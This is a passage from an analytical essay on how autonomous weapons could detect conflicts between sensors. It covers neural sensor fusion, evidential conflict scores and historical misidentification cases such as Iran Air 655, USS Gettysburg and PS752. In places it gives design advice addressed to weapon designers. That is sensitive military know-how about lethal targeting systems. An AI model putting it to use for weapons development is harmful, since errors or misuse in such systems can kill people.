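UP-Fuse holds up better because it estimates how reliable each part of the camera image is. During training, the researchers ran each image through the encoder twice, once clean and once after a random corruption such as fog or glare, and measured the distance d between the two sets of features. A small additional network learned to predict d from the corrupted features alone. In use, the system multiplies the camera's features by e^(−d), so a region with a predicted distance of 0.1 keeps 90% of its weight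 and one with a distance of 3 keeps 5%.

This estimate measures damage to the image, not disagreement between the sensors, so a sharp image of a decoy would keep nearly all its weight in the fusion. The design also depends on the lidar being sound, because only the camera has a reliability estimate.

Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar networks on nuScenes, the street-scene collection used in several earlier experiments. They corrupted one sensor at a time, with eight kinds of change to the camera image and three to the radar data. CRN, a detection network, lost up to 25% of its score when they blurred the image, but only 8% when they added errors of 200% to the radar's distances and 3% when they removed 70% of the radar points. In a network that estimates distances, blur raised the average error about fivefold, while the 200% radar errors raised it by 13%.

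These networks tolerate bad radar data mainly because they rely so little on the radar. Zhou and colleagues explain that detection networks commonly propose objects from the camera image first and then keep only the radar points that match one. This removes ghost echoes, but also the echo of a real aircraft that the camera missed. A weapon with this design would therefore discard the disagreements between camera and radar that it needs to detect.

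### Recovering the disagreement

The most direct remedy is to give each sensor its own output alongside the fused one. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* for networks that recognise human actions in video. They looked for cases where the fused answer was less confident than a single-source answer, such as 60% for the fusion and 90% for the camera alone. On all four datasets, such drops were 22% to 52% more common among wrong answers than right ones. The two main inputs were video frames and the motion computed from them, so they were less independent than a camera and a radar.

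The researchers then trained their network to avoid these drops, which made low overall confidence a better sign of an error. A weapon designer who wants to use the drops as an alarm should not copy that step, because it suppresses them.

Separate outputs take extra computation, and they may be poor. *SiMO* (2026), a study of networks that share data between vehicles, reports that competition between sensors during joint training makes it harder to produce branches that work alone. The network can learn to depend on the sensor that is easier to learn from, which leaves the other branch undertrained. The weak branch will then often contradict the strong one, so an alarm will be poor evidence that the target picture is wrong.

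Another option is to compare features inside the network. Zhou and colleagues suggest placing both sensors' features on one overhead map and checking whether they mark the same places as occupied. This can show which part of the scene is in conflict. It requires good alignment, however, and differences between features have no natural unit, so the alarm threshold has to come from test data. Where both sensors estimate a distance, the study proposes a simpler score:

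disagreement = |camera distance − radar distance| / (σ_camera + σ_radar)

Each σ is a sensor's reported uncertainty. The score resembles the scaled distance for tracks, but it adds the standard deviations instead of the variances. For two equally accurate, independent sensors, this makes the score about 30% lower for the same gap, so a threshold copied from the scaled-distance test would miss some conflicts. Both measures depend on accurate uncertainties, and Zhou and colleagues note that a sensor under attack can still report low uncertainty when it is wrong.

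A network can also learn to predict one sensor's data from another's, so that a large prediction error signals a conflict. Mohan describes a related method that rebuilds a failed sensor's missing features from the remaining sensors. *FusionSense* (2026) mentions an earlier model that detects corrupted inputs and compensates for them. Prediction works only for information the sensors share. A radar echo contains no information about an aircraft's markings, so a network that predicts them from radar can only reproduce what was common in its training data. Rebuilt features can also cause a hidden form of circular reporting. If radar data fill in for a failed camera, the two will agree because both sets of features came from the radar.

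These comparisons reveal a conflict, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement alone does not always show which sensor is at fault. They suggest predicting the present scene from the recent past and comparing each sensor's data with the prediction. If the camera's data deviates much more than the radar's, the camera is more likely to be wrong.

The temporal check should help with sudden faults, but a slow drift would carry over into the prediction. A frozen camera could make the check flag the wrong sensor. Suppose an aircraft flies straight at the weapon and then turns. The frozen image still matches the prediction of straight flight, while the working radar shows the turn and deviates from it. Zhou and colleagues tested neither the temporal check nor the disagreement score. A future test could corrupt one of two inputs and rate how well a network identifies the clean one, as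 *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) does.

### Reconciling separate answers

In *Information Coordination as a Bridge*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how well software resolves conflicts it has found. They used street scenes in which at least two sources had detected the same real object but disagreed about an attribute such as its type or heading. A conflict counted as resolved only if the method output the object once, with the right attributes.

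| Method | Conflicts resolved |
|---|---|
| Merging the lists unchanged | 0% |
| Four pipelines with a language model | 1.7% to 4.1% |
| Rule-based coordination | 91.7% |

The figures under 5% come from merging the lists unchanged, which necessarily keeps every contradiction, and from the researchers' own versions of the language-model pipelines, so they do not describe standard neural fusion. The researchers tested standard camera-lidar networks separately, and only on how well the sensors agreed about attributes such as type and position. On nuScenes, those networks scored 82% to 90%, and the rule-based method scored 98%.

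The successful rules are mostly familiar: gates based on the scaled distance, weights for each source's reliability, covariance intersection for sources that share data, and a chi-square test that marks doubtful results. This is good evidence for keeping such rules as a step after a neural network rather than replacing them with a network. But every conflict in the test involved a real object, so the 91.7% figure does not cover decoys or ghost echoes.

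### Networks that output evidence

An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence for each answer, which makes the conflict measures of Dempster-Shafer theory usable again. If there are K possible answers and the network gives each one evidence e of zero or more, then

S = K + the sum of all e

belief in an answer = e / S, and uncertainty = K / S

The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1. With evidence of 8 for "friend" and none for "hostile", S is 10, the belief in "friend" is 0.8 and the uncertainty is 0.2. With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1.

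Suppose a second sensor's network has evidence of 8 for "hostile". The conflict κ is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Dempster's rule gives each answer 0.44 and lowers the uncertainty to 0.11. The fused result therefore has less stated uncertainty than either source, even though the sources contradict each other. Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection*, attribute this to how the rule multiplies the two uncertainties.

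Discounted belief fusion avoids the problem by turning conflict into uncertainty before it averages the sources. Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation*, used a version that has the same discount formula as Martin's and takes κ as the conflict. With λ = 1, the uncertainty in the example rises to 0.71. *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (2024), which introduced the method, found that the method separated conflicting inputs from normal ones clearly when each source was confident, but poorly when the sources were unsure.

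The evidence that such scores track real errors is mixed. The best result comes from a distant field, recognizing emotions from combined voice, face, text and body signals. In *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition*, Usama and Jung (2026) used conflict to train their model and then to choose cases for human review. Reviewing 20% of cases caught 80% of the errors, four times as many as a random 20% would.

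In drone detection, which is closer to a weapon's task, conflict scores have added almost nothing. Suttorp and colleagues tested fusion on 318 pairs of visible and thermal videos. Fusing the two cameras gave a score of 0.670, compared with 0.604 for thermal alone and 0.598 for visible alone, but discounting for conflict did no better than plain averaging. There was hardly any conflict to discount, because a drone was in view nearly all the time and the system treated a missed detection as no information, which cannot conflict with anything.

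Treating misses this way keeps a blind camera from raising alarms or blocking the other camera. But it also discards the evidence when a camera that would normally detect the drone fails to do so.

Golovchits and colleagues got similar results with other sensors. In one experiment, their system used video, sound and radio signals to tell drones from background in 33 short recordings, with artificial noise added to the video and sound. Dempster's rule was right 97.5% of the time and simple averaging 97.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. The system was designed to handle severe conflict, defined as κ above 0.9, by using only the most certain sensor. κ reached that level only after the researchers degraded all three sensors, and by then the system was labelling almost everything a drone.

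In another experiment, with visible and infrared video, κ was zero by design, because it measures support for rival answers and the network could collect evidence for only one answer, "drone". A weapon's detector with a single "target" class would have the same defect.

The second experiment also tested whether the network's uncertainty could rank wrong detections above correct ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The uncertainty scored 0.96 to 0.97 across all detections, but 85% of those detections were errors, and many were easy to recognise by their low detection scores. Among confident detections, the ones a weapon might fire at, the uncertainty scored 0.82, and the detection score did at least as well, at 0.87. An operator who relied on the uncertainty to catch false targets would therefore do no better than one who used the detection score.

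The sensors in both studies rarely contradicted each other, so neither study shows that conflict scores fail when sensors do. A fair test would need many cases in which one sensor gives a wrong reading with high confidence while another is right.

### Unfamiliar inputs and shared training

Any learned conflict score can itself be wrong on inputs unlike the training data. In a weapon, these are the inputs that matter most, because a new decoy or an unusual aircraft is a likely cause of a corrupted target picture. According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), basic evidential networks have no mechanism for recognising inputs far from their training data and are overconfident about them. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) adds that many common training methods do not ensure that uncertainty shrinks as the data grow, so the reported uncertainty is a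 doubtful measure of what the network has learned.

In *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) propose using a separate model to estimate how common similar inputs were in the training data, then reducing the evidence assigned to rare ones. An unfamiliar aircraft should then produce high uncertainty instead of a confident wrong label. The aircraft will still produce little conflict, so a weapon with such a network would need to treat high uncertainty as a separate warning.

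The UP-Fuse results do not answer the objection. The damage UP-Fuse predicted correlated with the true damage at 0.96 for missing images, 0.73 for fog and 0.64 for colour changes, but its training had included all five kinds of corruption in that comparison. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing reliability estimates on corruptions left out of training.

The other objection is that networks trained on the same scenes may share blind spots. Possenti and colleagues observe that fusion methods often assume sensors degrade independently, and joint training gives a further reason to doubt that assumption. Training that rewards agreement between two branches can reduce disagreement either by correcting the branch that is wrong or by teaching both to rely on the same misleading cue.

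Training each sensor's branch of the network on different recordings would help keep the branches from making the same mistakes, but each would have less data to learn from. A check that needs no training examples is safer still, such as comparing the speed a radar measures with the change in its successive range readings. I don't see an equivalent check for a target's identity, because nearly every automatic judgement of identity relies on a library or a training set.

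### From roads to weapons

Most of this evidence comes from driving. The error rates will not carry over to weapons, but some of the other findings should. A network with one fused output gives no separate sensor results to compare, whether it is in a car or a missile, and a weapon's network could depend on a failed camera just as a car's does.

The Waymo street scans that Mohan and colleagues used contain 39 separate objects on average, along with roads and buildings, so a misaligned camera will disagree with the lidar in many places at once. With an aircraft in an empty sky, the sensors have only one object to compare and no background. The aircraft may also look tiny; in one of the drone collections that Golovchits and colleagues used, the typical drone covers about 40 pixels, roughly six by six. In the street scenes of Cao and colleagues, size mattered more than range in determining which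 sensor found an object, but a designer can't assume this holds at 20 kilometres.

Drivers also have no reason to deceive a car's sensors. The attacks in Zhou and colleagues' study only made the results worse and affected one sensor at a time, while a good decoy can mislead several at once. None of the driving or drone networks identified which side a target belonged to, and a developer training one to do this would have far fewer recordings of enemy aircraft than of ordinary cars.

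No armed force appears to have published error rates for a learned conflict check in a weapon. The nearest public results are the two drone studies from the University of Amsterdam, which use open data. A more cautious design would follow NATO's identification process, which, according to public descriptions, keeps a separate likelihood vector for each source. A neural network could supply each vector, and the existing conflict tests would still work.

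Keeping the sensors' outputs separate would reduce accuracy somewhat. When Golovchits and colleagues replaced merged features with separate outputs for the visible and infrared cameras, the tracking score fell from 64 to about 56. They also changed the output layers, which may account for part of the drop.

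## Incidents in which the sources conflicted, or could not

No public inquiry appears to describe an autonomous weapon that fired, or held fire, because its sensors disagreed. The closest evidence comes from cases in which people had minutes to decide whether a target picture was right. Four of these cases have enough records to compare what each source indicated with what was true. They cannot be used to estimate error rates, because inquiries follow disasters and correct decisions to hold fire are rarely reported.

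### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

Just after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from a base in the United States. Four more reports followed within minutes, and the computers rated the alarm highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in the bunker that received the data, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

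He was right. The satellites detected the heat of rocket engines and viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against dark space. That night the sun, some high clouds and a satellite lined up so that reflected sunlight looked like engine heat.

| Source | What it indicated | How much that was worth |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite infrared sensor | Five launches | Little, because sunlight caused all five reports |
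| Satellite visible-light image | No missile that operators could make out | Little, because the view was poor |
| Ground radars | Nothing | At first nothing, because real missiles would still have been below the horizon |

The five reports all came from one kind of sensor under one lighting condition, so whatever caused one false report could cause another, and the five did not count as independent evidence. The reliability rating had the same weakness, because the computers were checking the satellite's data against itself.

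The blank radar screens are harder to interpret. An object at height h is above a radar's horizon only within a ground distance of

distance = R × arccos(R / (R + h))

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres, and the angle is in radians. An intercontinental missile at the top of its path, about 1,200 kilometres up, is visible to radars within about 3,600 kilometres. Lower down, the distance is much shorter. For roughly the first ten minutes, then, the Soviet radars would have shown nothing whether or not the attack was real. In the terms used earlier, one source was not yet able to answer, so there was no contradiction.

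Once real missiles would have come into view, the blank screens became strong evidence. If a radar misses each missile 10% of the time and the misses are independent, it misses all five once in 100,000 attacks. A fault that blinds the whole radar is more likely than that. If such a fault is present 1% of the time, a blank screen favours a false alarm by about 100 to 1. (These rates are invented.)

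Petrov did not wait for that evidence. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that the radars had confirmed nothing. He also admitted that he had not been sure. His first reason was that the report conflicted with what he expected an attack to look like. Software could detect that conflict only if someone had given it a model of an enemy's first strike, and if the model was wrong, the software would have classified a real attack that started small as a false alarm.

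The case is weak evidence that a human is safer than a machine, though it is sometimes told as proof, because another officer might have passed the alarm on. It is better evidence about what counts as confirmation. A machine that waited for the radars, rather than treating the satellite's high rating as confirmation, would have been right without any intuition. Soviet engineers later added a comparison with a satellite in a different orbit, which viewed the same missile fields from another angle. Both satellites used the same physics, but sunlight could not easily cause a false alarm in both at once.

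### Dual phenomenology

Under a standing US rule called dual phenomenology, officers look for a missile attack with two kinds of sensor that depend on different physical effects before they treat it as confirmed. In practice, the sensors are infrared satellites and ground radars.

A satellite detects a missile's hot exhaust within about a minute of launch, while the engine is burning. Minutes later, the missile rises above a radar's horizon, and the radar detects the echo from its body. Officers then compare the two sensors' data on the number of objects, where they came from and where they are heading. The method works because few other things produce both signals. Sunlit cloud can resemble exhaust in satellite data, but it does not produce the radar echo of a missile over the Arctic. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland gave a false warning of attack when it picked up echoes from the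 rising moon, which has no exhaust for a satellite to detect.

Requiring both the satellite and the radar to detect an attack misses more attacks than relying on either alone. If each independently detects 99% of attacks, both detect 98%. The delay is a larger problem. If the satellite reports after one minute and the radar after ten, waiting for confirmation takes nine minutes of a flight that lasts about thirty. A missile from a submarine near the coast may arrive in only ten to fifteen minutes. A hypersonic glider at a height of 50 kilometres comes over the horizon only about 800 kilometres from the radar. At 5 kilometres a second, it covers that distance in less than three minutes.

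The rule also protects only against errors that arise before the comparison. In November 1979, a training exercise got into the live warning computers in Colorado, and the displays showed a large Soviet attack. Officers contacted the satellite and radar operators directly and learned that no sensor had detected anything. Comparing two displays fed by the same computers would not have revealed the error.

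A similar rule would add almost no delay for the weapon beside the airfield, because its radar and infrared camera can detect an approaching aircraft at about the same time. But the rule would confirm only that something was there. That is nearly enough in missile warning, since an object rising from an enemy's missile field is unlikely to be friendly. In the other three cases, an aircraft was there but was misidentified.

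### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers recorded their data second by second, so investigators could compare the recording with the crew's memories. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) presents both accounts.

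The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The missiles hit the plane seven minutes and eight seconds after it first appeared on the ship's radar. The captain learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he fired.

| Source | What it indicated | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's radar | A steady climb, to 13,500 feet at impact | A rapid descent towards the ship |
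| Altitude reports from the aircraft's transponder | A steady climb, to 12,900 feet three seconds before impact | A rapid descent towards the ship |
| IFF replies linked to the track | Only Mode III, code 6760 | A military code typical of an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| Detector of radar emissions | Nothing | Nothing |
| Radio | No answer to repeated warnings | No answer |

The two sensor sources for altitude agreed and were right, but a sailor, the tactical information coordinator, contradicted them by calling out falling altitudes over the internal voice circuit. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, wrote that the sailor's own console would have shown the exact opposite.

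Between 16 and 12 nautical miles from the ship, the recorded altitude rose by 1,140 feet. The rate of descent reported to the captain, 1,000 feet a mile, would have lowered it by 4,000 feet. Over those four miles the two accounts diverged by more than 5,000 feet, far more than any sensor noise. Software could have detected this at once, but no software monitored the voice circuit, and the large screens in front of the captain could not display altitude. The officer who advised him on air defence had the altitude on a console but did not look at it. He told investigators that he had no reason to doubt the people who were reporting.

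An autonomous weapon would have avoided this mistake, because it would have read the altitude directly from its sensors. The military IFF reading is closer to an error that a weapon could make. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. One operator saw a Mode II reply, code 1100, on a separate indicator. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code, so he announced that the aircraft was an F-14. Two others recalled seeing the Mode II reply too.

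A fighter can send both modes, so the readings would have been consistent if they came from one aircraft, but they probably came from different ones. The operator had set the indicator to receive replies from the distance of the airport, 47 nautical miles away, and this setting did not follow the aircraft automatically. When he reported the code, the Airbus was 34 miles from the ship, about 13 miles closer than the setting. The inquiry considered it plausible that the reply came from a military aircraft on the ground, although nobody could verify this. The main combat system, which attaches every IFF reply to a track, never attached a Mode II reply to the airliner. The automatic association therefore avoided the operator's error.

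The track number added another opportunity for confusion:

1. The Vincennes first reported the airliner on the data link as track 4474.
2. An American frigate about 18 miles away, USS Sides, reported the same aircraft as track 4131.
3. The Vincennes's system recognised that the two were one aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474.
4. About three minutes later, a British warship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away.
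5. In the next minute, an operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds.

A popular explanation for the false descent is that someone asked about the airliner's old number, 4474, and got the altitude of the aircraft that had taken it over. The evidence for it is mixed. Two crew members remembered the airliner flying at about 450 knots and 7,800 feet. That speed is close to the other aircraft's 448 knots, whereas the airliner was recorded at about 380 knots and was far higher. However, according to the record, a fire-control operator called up 4474, and neither of those two crew members held that post. They may instead have remembered the falling wreckage, since the airliner's track also passed through 7,800 feet after the missiles hit it.

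The inquiry's reviewers preferred a psychological explanation. Medical experts suggested that the coordinator, convinced he was watching an attack, had unconsciously rejected data that did not fit. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, conceded that the investigation had not satisfactorily reconciled the reports of a descent with the recording.

Whatever happened that day, reused numbers are a hazard for software. If a program stores "4474: hostile" and doesn't update the reference when the number is reused, it will attach the label to a different aircraft. A position check would catch the error here, because the two aircraft were about 100 miles apart, but it might miss the error in a crowded sky.

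Some people doubted that the aircraft was an F-14. An officer on the Vincennes stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the Sides, two men identified it as a pilgrim flight from its code and its climb. Their captain judged it no threat to his ship and turned his attention to another aircraft. The two ships had much the same sensor data, so a third or fourth radar would probably not have helped the Vincennes.

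Crist thought that the last report, which wrongly had the airliner descending, may have been pivotal in the captain's decision to fire. Crowe doubted that this one report settled the matter, and he argued that the captain would have treated the aircraft as hostile even without the F-14 label. Standing orders gave every track from Iran the label "unknown assumed enemy". An autonomous weapon with the same default label, and a rule to fire at anything that keeps approaching and ignores warnings, could have shot down the airliner even if every sensor reading had been correct and there had been no conflict to detect.

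The false picture persisted after the engagement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe's first public account said the airliner was diving and outside its air corridor. The inquiry found that it was climbing and within the corridor.

### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One destroyed a jet, whose crew of two ejected and survived. The other passed just behind a second jet. The ship also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

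Press accounts differ on when the first shot was fired. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* puts it shortly before 2 a.m. local time. Marine Corps Times, which follows the investigators' timeline, gives 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. Zulu (UTC) on 21 December. Yemen and Saudi Arabia are three hours ahead, so the firing began at about 2:25 a.m. there on the 22nd. The Zulu time is the better figure because it comes from the investigation and does not depend on which local time a reporter meant.

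The Navy released its heavily redacted, 152-page investigation in December 2025. The cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the ships, although several sources could have revealed the error.

| Source | Condition that night |
|---|---|
| Ship's own radar | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots |
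| IFF | Intermittent faults; the watch did not know that it had failed |
| Link 16, the data link on which friendly jets also report their positions | Degraded for weeks; down for about three hours earlier that evening |
| Radar aircraft overhead, an E-2D Hawkeye | Radar malfunction |
| Displays elsewhere in the carrier group | Friendly tracks, noticed as the firing began |

In passages that TWZ quotes, watchstanders described several IFF faults: old replies that stayed on the screen, missing replies in the newest encrypted mode, tracks that spiralled, and IFF that failed to correlate with the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), the network on which ships share radar measurements. A reply that doesn't correlate with a network track may arrive and still not mark the right aircraft as a friend. Station HYPO's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* claims that the network itself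 was down and that a working network would have prevented the shooting. The passages in TWZ describe a different fault, a failure to connect IFF with the network, so the blog's claim needs better evidence.

A failure of identification friend or foe (IFF) is dangerous because it looks like an ordinary result. The system receives no reply, just as it would from a cruise missile. By contrast, if a radar shows an aircraft 10 kilometres from its true position, another sensor can contradict it. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown" contacts. "Unknown" is compatible with every other label, so a conflict measure such as κ would have returned zero.

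How much weight the lack of a reply deserved depended on whether the IFF equipment worked. As an invented example, suppose that one in ten approaching tracks is a missile, that missiles never reply, and that 99% of friendly jets reply when IFF is working.

| State of the equipment | Chance that a silent track is a missile |
|---|---|
| IFF always works | 92% |
| IFF works half the time | 18% |
| IFF never works | 10% |

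A crew that assumes the conditions in the first row when those in the second apply will be badly overconfident. Adding Link 16 makes the overconfidence worse. If the crew assumes that both systems are working and that they fail independently, the probability that a contact appearing on neither is a missile is 99.9%. If each system really works only half the time, the probability is 30%. Marine Corps Times quotes the investigators as describing the crew's "expectation and false belief" that both were working.

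Military practice reinforces the error by placing the burden of proof on the aircraft. According to *Friend or Foe* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1989), this has been the rule for years, and an aircraft that fails to prove itself friendly will almost certainly be considered hostile. The rule assumes that the failure is the aircraft's, but if the ship's own equipment has failed, the aircraft cannot prove itself friendly.

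The information needed to expose the fault existed. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new watch had just taken over and did not know about the IFF malfunction. The jets appeared as unknown despite "multiple data points" that, the newspaper reported, should have marked them as friendly. Software could pass a record of the faults it had detected from one watch to the next. It could also have tested the interrogator on the ship's own helicopter, a known friend, although an interrogator with an intermittent fault may pass such a test and fail a minute later.

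Another check is to count the friendly aircraft still in the air. The carrier's crew knew how many of its jets had not yet landed, while observers on the Gettysburg believed that all of them had. A program that compared the two numbers would have found a contradiction without any reply from the aircraft. The comparison turns a missing signal into a positive claim, "no friendly aircraft are in the air", which can be disproved using another source. It would need a working link to the carrier and an up-to-date count.

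Others in the strike group could see the conflict. At 11:25, a legal officer on the group's staff noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces, on what the cruiser had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The staff's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, according to Marine Corps Times. The officer probably noticed the blue tracks too late to stop the first shot, but the second followed within about a minute. An automatic veto triggered by any friendly label on the network would have acted faster than the staff did, but it would have depended on the same data links that had been failing for weeks.

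The faults affected more than one ship. A Navy officer told TWZ that the problem connecting IFF with other systems existed "across the board", and the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting its combat software. Comparing pictures between ships may therefore miss an error if the ships run the same defective code. Business Insider reports that the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the Gettysburg's interoperability system early in the deployment, but people did not connect this weakness with the decision to fire.

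U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames the event on poor joint training, a lack of challenge from the crew and weak cohesion in the group, rather than on a sensor fault. Its summary does not mention equipment. The full report called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that sailors relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

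That last finding matters most for an autonomous weapon. A crew can, at least in principle, stop trusting its equipment, but an autonomous weapon relies on its equipment completely unless its designers have given it some estimate of whether each source is working. It would also have missed the spoken plea on the radio. A simple rule that "unknown" never justifies a shot would have spared both jets, but it would have let real missiles through on a night when they were expected. We can't judge that trade-off from this case because the number of real missiles that also appeared as "unknown" is not public.

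### Ukraine International 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked American forces in Iraq hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* recounts that Iran admitted responsibility only after Canada had announced that a missile caused the crash. The details of the sensor error deserve some caution because they come from Iran's own civil aviation investigators.

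According to FlightGlobal, the unit moved to a new position at 04:54 that morning. Its crew did not realign the system with north afterwards, which left an error of 107°. According to Iran's factual report of July 2020, quoted by DW, this "initiated a hazard chain". Janes reported that the crew believed the airliner was approaching from roughly the south-west, when it was coming from Tehran's international airport, to the south-east. An ordinary departure therefore looked like an aircraft flying towards the capital.

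The American army network described earlier allowed for a north-alignment error of about a tenth of a degree. The error here was more than 900 times as large, and at a range of 10 kilometres it moved the aircraft's apparent position by 16 kilometres. Yet nothing inside the unit would have looked wrong, because the error rotated the whole picture by the same angle.

| Comparison | Would it reveal the error? |
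|---|---|
| Radar range against radar speed | No, because rotation changes neither |
| Radar track against the missile's aim | No, because both use the same false north |
| Track against the airport's departures | Yes |
| Track against another unit's radar | Yes |

This error, like the smaller heading error discussed earlier, did not spoil the missile's aim, and extra radars that shared the same reference would not have revealed it.

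Other flights could in principle have served as an outside reference. According to FlightGlobal, four left the airport between 05:00 and 05:39, after the unit had moved. If the unit's radar was on and had them in range, each should have appeared 107° away from its real path. A program with access to the departures could have found the rotation from one flight and confirmed it with the next. It is unclear whether the radar observed those flights, and there is no sign that anyone made this comparison.

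The most direct second source was the Air Defense Coordination Center, the military office that supervises such units. It had cleared the airliner's departure, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020). Echo Live's *Iran blames misalignment and bad communication for shooting down Ukrainian jet* reports that the unit tried to report the target but could not reach its command centre. The operator then breached procedure by firing without confirmation, and fired again. According to Iran's final report, as summarised in Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*, the unit had misidentified the airliner as a hostile target.

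One source was wrong and the other was right, but the software never had both answers to compare, so no conflict measure could have worked. The procedure did cover this situation, since the unit was not supposed to fire without confirmation. An autonomous weapon could follow that rule more strictly than a frightened operator.

Militaries want autonomous weapons partly because they can keep working when an enemy jams their communications. A weapon that must hear from a command centre before each shot loses that advantage, while one that may fire when it hears nothing can repeat the operator's decision to fire without a reply. Getting the second source locally would partly solve this. The weapon could find north from satellite signals and check its own alignment against it, which would have exposed the 107° error before any aircraft appeared. It could also receive the position that many airliners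 broadcast by radio, but this is less secure because an enemy can broadcast a false position or jam the signal.

### The losses of 2026

Friendly fire brought down American jets again in 2026, with F-15s lost over Kuwait in March and another incident in December. Neither event yet supports a conclusion about sensors.

Commentary on the Kuwait losses has focused on the Patriot, an American air-defence system that Kuwait operates. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* observes that Patriot software should recognise allied aircraft, and that the ballistic missiles the system mainly defends against look very different from an F-15 on sensors. The article finds it unclear why the program would confuse the two. The question is reasonable, but it assumes that the program did confuse them. An IFF failure like the Gettysburg's, a reply attached to the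 wrong track, or an operator who overrode a correct label could each have caused the same loss.

The records would differ under each explanation. Under the first, the jets' transponders might have recorded a query and a reply that the ground unit never processed. Under the second, the unit's log would show a valid reply matched to the wrong aircraft. Under the third, the software would have labeled the aircraft "friend" until someone changed the label. No published finding on the Kuwait losses includes such records, and the December loss happened only days ago.
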